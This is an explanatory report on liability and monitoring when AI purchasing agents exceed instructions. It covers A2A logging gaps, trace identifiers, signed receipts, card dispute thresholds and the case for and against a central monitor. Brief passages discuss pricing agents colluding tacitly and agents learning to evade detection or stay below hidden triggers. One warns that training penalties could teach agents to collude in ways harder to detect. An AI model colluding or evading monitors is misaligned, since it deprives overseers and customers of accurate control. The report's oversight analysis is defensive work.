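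A New York enforcement attorney argued in November 2026 that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). A provider can fix a fault once for all its customers and spread the cost among them, but it can't know what a customer left unsaid. Goodwin describes an agent that books a flight matching every instruction but leaves the traveler one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. If providers paid for every such disappointment, customers would have a reason to write vague instructions, and a few would have a reason to invent errors. American Express plans to cover only departures from instructions that software can check, which avoids much of this problem but would leave the traveler to bear the loss in Goodwin's example.

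The argument for making merchants bear the loss is that they know their own products. A distributor knows how many boxes are in a case, can question an odd order and can resell returned goods. But the merchant didn't choose the agent and never saw the instruction the agent was given. Goodwin notes that large merchants can shift the risk to agent platforms by contract and that small ones usually can't. A merchant that keeps losing money on agents may block them.

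Card networks can see the same agent at thousands of shops, and they can expel it or pool the losses. American Express can offer its cover partly because it issues many of its own cards, whereas Visa has to work through banks. If fees on all sales fund the pool, shops that never sell to agents help cover losses at shops that do. Many orders between firms are paid by invoice and bank transfer, so no network can track the agent, expel it or pool the losses.

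For firms that trade regularly, the Article 4A approach has the most to recommend it. The two sides agree on checks, whoever skips one pays for the loss, and the principal pays if neither side skipped any. The court in the Patco case also required the checks to be reasonable, which would keep a distributor from escaping liability by writing weak ones. Shoppers can't negotiate checks with every shop, so it makes more sense for their agent's provider to cover losses when the agent clearly departs from a recorded instruction.

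Either arrangement fails if the firm that made the mistake also holds the only record of it. Contracts can require each firm to record what its agent received and how the agent interpreted it, and can specify that a firm loses a disputed point if it can't produce its record. The distributor would then have to show why its agent read "40" as cases, or take the boxes back.

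## Monitoring transactions that cross firms

A contract can require each firm to keep records, but a firm can record only what it sees. The hospital had the buyer's instruction, the distributor had its agent's reading of the order, and the carrier had a request to move 40 cases. "Monitoring" can refer to four activities that need different amounts of this information.

| Activity | What it requires | Who could do it for the hospital's order |
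|---|---|---|
| Logging one's own actions | Access to one's own systems | Each of the three firms |
| Reconstructing the chain afterward | Every firm's records and a way to match them | The three firms together, or a court that can demand the records |
| Detecting misuse while it happens | Live data and the power to stop a transaction | The distributor for orders, a bank or card network for payments |
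| Supervising a whole network | Data from many firms that don't deal with one another | A network operator, a large platform or a regulator |

### Hospital access logs

HIPAA's security rule requires hospitals to log activity in the systems that hold patient records and to review those logs regularly. A typical log lists who opened which chart and when.

Logs are of little use if no one reads them. From April 2011 to April 2012, someone used the login of a former employee of a doctor's office every day to open records at Memorial Healthcare System, a Florida hospital group. The intrusion affected 80,000 people. In 2017 Memorial paid $5.5 million to settle with the government, which found that Memorial hadn't regularly reviewed its logs, although its own assessments had identified the risk. The employee had worked for a separate organization, so Memorial's staff list wouldn't have shown the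 departure.

American patients can also ask a hospital for a list of certain disclosures of their records over the previous six years. The list leaves out disclosures for treatment, payment and the hospital's own operations, which account for most sharing. In 2009 the HITECH Act required the health department to add those made through electronic records. The department proposed a rule in 2011, hospitals objected to the cost, and the department later said it would withdraw the proposal. If someone obtains records by falsely claiming to treat a patient, as Epic alleges in the Health Gorilla case, the hospital logs the disclosure as treatment and the patient's list doesn't include it.

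### Card payments: scoring and dispute thresholds

Card networks check payments as they occur. *Why Trust is the Ultimate Currency in Agentic Commerce* (Lobo, 2025) reports that Visa analyzes 500 data elements in each of more than 200 billion transactions a year. The issuing bank can use the resulting risk score when deciding whether to approve a payment.

A card network can find patterns that a single bank would miss. Suppose thieves steal card numbers from one shop and use 50 of them, issued by 30 different banks. Most of the banks see only one or two cases of fraud, but the network can see that all 50 customers had recently paid at the same shop.

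Visa also penalizes merchants that have too many fraud reports and disputes. According to its fact sheet, Visa (2025) divides a merchant's total for the month by its number of settled sales, counting only payments made without the card present, which are mostly online. Since 1 April 2026 the threshold has been 1.5% in the United States, Canada, the European Union and the Asia-Pacific region, down from 2.2%. It applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in the month. A merchant that breaches the threshold more than once in 12 months faces a fee of $8 for each further case, according to the payment processor Checkout.com's *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program*.

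A shop with 5,000 sales and 1,000 disputes has a ratio of 20% but falls below the minimum. Visa also applies a lower threshold, 0.5%, to all the sales an acquirer processes, which catches some of these shops indirectly by giving the acquirer a reason to deal with them. Merchants can improve their ratio without making fewer mistakes by settling disputes before the formal process begins, because Visa leaves out many disputes settled this way.

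The ratio counts a stolen card and an agent's misreading alike, which could lead shops to refuse agents. Suppose a shop has 200,000 online sales a month and 2,600 cases, a ratio of 1.3%. It then starts accepting agents, which add 10,000 sales, and customers dispute 600 of these because the agent bought the wrong thing. The ratio rises to 3,200 / 210,000, or 1.52%, and the fees could reach $25,600 a month. If the shop earns less than $2.56 on each agent sale, it would be better off blocking every agent.

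Visa could avoid this by counting agent purchases separately. Lobo says Visa is giving them their own transaction identifiers so that banks can apply different risk rules to them. If Visa also published dispute rates for each agent provider, shops could block the providers with the highest rates and keep the rest.

### Invoices that go to the tax authority

Some governments receive a copy of every invoice between firms. *Enhancement of the e-Invoicing Systems by Increasing the Efficiency of Workflows* (2020) calls this the clearance model, in which the tax authority is connected to buyers and sellers. In Italy, suppliers have had to send most invoices through a government exchange since 2019, which checks each invoice's format and tax numbers before passing it to the buyer.

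The method works because the two firms have opposite interests. Under a value-added tax, a buyer can reclaim the tax on its purchases, so it wants the invoice on record, while a dishonest seller wants to hide the sale. The authority can compare the two firms' tax returns with the invoice.

Peru required electronic invoices from successive groups of firms, which let researchers compare firms that already used them with firms that didn't yet. Matthieu Bellon and colleagues (2022) found that reported sales, purchases and value added rose by more than 5% in a firm's first year of electronic invoicing. The effect was concentrated among small firms and in industries where evasion was common. Some of the increase may reflect better bookkeeping.

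Shoppers normally can't reclaim the tax and so have no reason to want a receipt. The state of São Paulo in Brazil rewarded them for asking for one and let them check online whether the shop had reported the sale. Joana Naritomi (2019) estimated that retailers' reported revenue rose by at least 21% over four years.

Comparing two sides' records doesn't reveal a mistake that both have accepted. If the hospital had been in Italy, the exchange would have passed the $36,000 invoice, because its format was valid and both firms had recorded the same amount.

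### What an A2A exchange records

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires a task to have an identifier and a current state. Most other fields are optional, including the time of the last change, the message history and a context identifier that groups related tasks. A task stores only its latest state, so a finished task may be marked "completed" with no record that it paused for a question. The agent doing the work decides which messages to keep, and it may later delete the task.

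Four things that an investigator would want are missing:

- **The principal's instruction.** The distributor receives the message that the hospital's agent wrote, but not what the buyer told the agent.
- **The reasons for a choice.** Xiong and colleagues give the example of an agent that delegates a financial risk assessment and gets back "Low Risk". The protocols give it no way to demand proof of which data the other agent analyzed.
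- **The subcontractor's steps.** A message has a field for citing related tasks, but using it is optional.
- **The caller's identity.** Credentials travel in the web request that carries the message, so a stored task doesn't by itself show who placed the order.

A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, written before version 1.0, recommends but does not require logs and audit trails that would supply some of this. That is consistent with the five-protocol comparison, which marked audit as absent from A2A.

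Even a careful log can omit the details of a request. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to log a description of every task, but its sample record has no field for one. The record lists the calling agent, the skill, the authorization, the outcome and the duration. For the hospital's order, it would show an authorized caller and a "completed" task, but not the quantity ordered.

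An agent's reasons are harder to log, because a language model's written explanation may not match what produced its choice. The interpretation the agent acted on is easier to record. A log entry showing that the distributor's agent had assumed the unit would have been enough to find the mistake.

### What the three firms could see

| Fact | Hospital | Distributor | Carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's instruction ("40 boxes") | Yes | No | No |
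| Agent's message ("40" at $90) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distributor's reading ("40 cases") | No | Only if its agent logged it | No |
| Confirmation for $36,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Request to move 40 cases | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the distributor has the identifiers of both tasks, so the hospital can't ask the carrier about the truck.

A shared trace identifier would solve this. The W3C's Trace Context standard, which the A2A guide recommends, adds a line like this to each web request:

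`traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The long middle part identifies the whole chain, and the shorter part after it identifies the step that made the call. The hospital's software would generate both identifiers and log them with its order. When the distributor's agent contacted the carrier, the distributor's software would pass on the same chain identifier with a new step identifier. After a dispute, an investigator could search all three firms' logs for the chain identifier and use the step identifiers to work out who called whom.

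The standard lets a firm break the chain by starting a new trace when a request arrives from outside, and some firms do this for security. Many firms also store only a sample of their traces to save money. If each of the three firms independently kept one trace in ten, all three would have records for only one order in a thousand.

A trace identifier doesn't show on whose behalf an agent acted. Kube Agentic Networking, a group that works on the Kubernetes software for running programs on many machines, proposes also passing on the identifier of the user who delegated authority to the agent. This makes sense inside one company, but a carrier doesn't need to know which hospital employee ordered the tubing. A code that only the hospital can match to a person would be enough.

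### Signed receipts

A trace identifier helps an investigator find records, but it doesn't stop a firm from altering them. Signatures help, but how much depends on who signs.

In *InterSAGE* (2026), each agent signs a log of its own actions. A hash links each entry to the one before, so a later change would break the chain. The signing key is in a part of the system that the agent's model can't reach. An attacker who takes over the agent can't rewrite its earlier entries, but the log is reliable only up to the takeover.

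Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, argues that an agent shouldn't be the source of the evidence about its own conduct. Figuera's protocol, Sello, has the service that receives a request sign the receipt. In the hospital's case it would work like this:

1. The hospital gives its agent a signed token that contains the hospital's public encryption key. The agent can't replace the key without invalidating the signature.
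2. The agent presents the token to the distributor's service with the order.
3. The service writes a receipt with the time, the result, and hashes of what it received and what it returned. It encrypts the receipt so that only the hospital can read it, and then signs it.
4. The service publishes the receipt in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed.
5. The hospital finds the receipt through a hash of its token, checks the signature and decrypts it.

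AS2's signed receipts already gave EDI partners similar proof of what the other side had received. Sello adds encryption and the public log, which together protect the hospital if someone tampers with its agent or the agent supplier's records.

Figuera acknowledges that an agent leaves no receipt if it never calls a service, that dishonest services can issue false receipts, and that services currently have no reason to issue any. The public log could also reveal trade information. The contents are encrypted, but the identifier of the service's key and the hash of the token are not. A rival could therefore count the agent requests a distributor handles, in total and for each token.

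A receipt with only hashes would prove that the distributor received "40" and returned a total of $36,000. It wouldn't prove how the distributor's agent read the order, which is the point in dispute. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, recommends that both agents send a structured statement of the terms before either commits. If the distributor's agent had sent "400 boxes in 40 cases, $36,000", a few lines of code at the hospital could have compared that with the buyer's 40 boxes. But someone has to add that check rather than rely on the hospital's agent, which had already filed a $36,000 confirmation without objecting.

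### Rebuilding a chain from preserved records

Two research prototypes from 2026 deal with the links between records. *A2A-CaseVerify* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) considers an insurance claim. A doctor starts a case, the doctor's agent orders a test, a laboratory's agent returns the result, and an insurer's agent receives the claim. An investigator may have to check this chain months later, when some of the agents no longer exist.

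Their software stores the A2A messages and business events, along with a link from each event to the one it depends on. It computes a hash of each event and link, then combines the hashes into a Merkle root, a single value that changes if anyone alters a record. The investigator's software recomputes the root, then checks that all the required events are there, belong to the same case and happened in the right order. A genuine, unaltered laboratory result from another patient's case would fail these checks.

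Alshammari and Bahsi tested one valid set of records and 13 deliberately altered versions. The software accepted the valid set and rejected all 13 altered versions, each for the right reason. It also accepted a valid set made with A2A's official Python toolkit. The tests were small, and the researchers designed them. The method also assumes that someone trustworthy stored the original root. The hospital's order would pass such a check because every step happened in the right sequence.

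During a negotiation, a firm's compliance check may cover an offer that the seller later revises, and separate logs may not show which version the buyer accepted. To address this, *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) proposes that an acceptance contain a hash of the exact offer, much like AP2's closed mandates, and that the seller's confirmation contain a hash of the acceptance. If the hospital's budget software had approved an offer of $3,600, the approval couldn't count for a $36,000 one.

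Eberhardt and Habiba worked through the case of an airline that books rooms for stranded passengers at three competing hotels. The hotels mustn't see one another's terms, so each sees only its own exchange with the airline, and only the airline can connect all three deals. A shared record therefore gives the hotels little that ordinary messages don't, although it might help an airline employee or agent who joins late. Eberhardt and Habiba built only the coordination part, in a test environment. They specified an experiment to compare the design with equally well-recorded direct messages, but haven't reported running it.

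### Measurements and incident reports

There is much more published work on designs for tracing agents than on what agents are doing. Lobo reports that generative AI sources sent over 4,700% more traffic to US retail websites in July 2025 than a year earlier. That growth started from a small base and includes people who clicked a link in a chatbot's answer. It doesn't show how many purchases agents made, or how many went wrong. Visa's separate identifiers should let it count both for card payments, but many orders between firms don't go through a card network.

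Incident reports could fill part of the gap. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for agents and shared systems for reporting incidents. Reid and colleagues recommend that firms on a shared platform agree to report incidents to one another, because a fault that starts at one firm may show up only at another. They also want firms to sign their own agents' records and share a way to link each agent to a responsible firm.

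Governments have gone less far. ONC says that health organizations typically need audit logs that tie AI requests to specific users, agents and organizations. NIST's *New Concept Paper on Identity and Authority of Software Agents* (2026) invited comments on auditing and on non-repudiation, which means preventing a sender from later denying an action. Neither requires firms to share what they find.

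### The case for a central monitor

Some harm is invisible to every firm involved. Suppose 300 hospitals use the same supplier's agent, each places 20 orders a month, and the agent gets one order in 200 wrong. The supplier then changes the model, and the error rate doubles. Each hospital goes from about one mistake every ten months to one every five, too small a change to notice. Across all 300 hospitals, the total rises from about 30 a month to about 60, while chance alone would rarely move it by more than 11. The supplier could notice this if hospitals reported their errors, but it would have a reason to keep quiet.

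Agents can also cause harm without any of them making a mistake. If a rumor of a shortage led all 300 hospitals' agents to order 80 boxes each instead of 40, each order would look prudent. But together the agents would order 24,000 boxes in a month when distributors expected 12,000, and the empty shelves would seem to confirm the rumor. Reid and colleagues suggest quotas for shared resources and automatic pauses, like those on stock exchanges, when many agents act alike. They would keep the trigger levels secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them.

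Pricing poses a similar problem. Without communicating, sellers' agents may learn that rivals match every price cut, and so stop cutting prices. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German fuel stations in which margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three stations after the stations adopted pricing software. The software was simpler than today's agents and had no channel for agreeing on prices. A driver comparing two stations would have seen nothing odd. Reid and colleagues suggest that a marketplace could look for prices that move together, and that firms could review their own agents' reasoning. But they warn that penalizing agents during training for what these reviews find could teach them to collude in ways that are harder to detect.

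### Objections to a central monitor

A monitor that could find collusion would need access to prices, which firms treat as trade secrets. If distributors ran the monitor themselves, it could make collusion easier by showing each one what its rivals charge. The airline has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the one firm that can see all three hotel deals is also a party to them.

Orders can contain personal data even when they don't name anyone. A monthly delivery of a rare drug to one address reveals a diagnosis. Italy's privacy regulator objected to how much detail the tax exchange would collect, and the government kept patients' medical bills out of it.

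Whoever runs a central monitor also gains the same kind of power as the operator of a single agent registry, and one break-in could expose every firm's transactions.

Much of the benefit doesn't require a central store of full records, though. Each firm could keep its own signed records and send the monitor only monthly counts for each agent, such as orders placed and orders disputed. That would be enough to notice the faulty model update at the 300 hospitals. If an agent's error rate crossed a threshold, the monitor could ask the firms for the records of that agent's orders. The monitor could also hold a hash of each record, so that it could tell if a firm had altered the record before handing it over. Firms would need to add a random number to each record before hashing it, because an outsider could otherwise work out an order's details by trying every likely quantity and price until the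 hash matched.

Counts wouldn't reveal collusion or a rush to buy. Marketplaces already have the orders and prices on their own platforms, and competition authorities can legally demand prices when they suspect a cartel. Leaving those problems to them makes more sense than giving one body all the data.

Firms might underreport their errors, so both sides of each order should send counts. If the hospital reports 20 orders from its agent and the distributor reports 17, someone has to explain the difference. Tax authorities check for underreporting in the same way, by comparing buyers' and sellers' invoices. They can also fine a firm that sends nothing, but no one can require firms that use A2A to report. A voluntary scheme would therefore probably attract the firms with the fewest errors.
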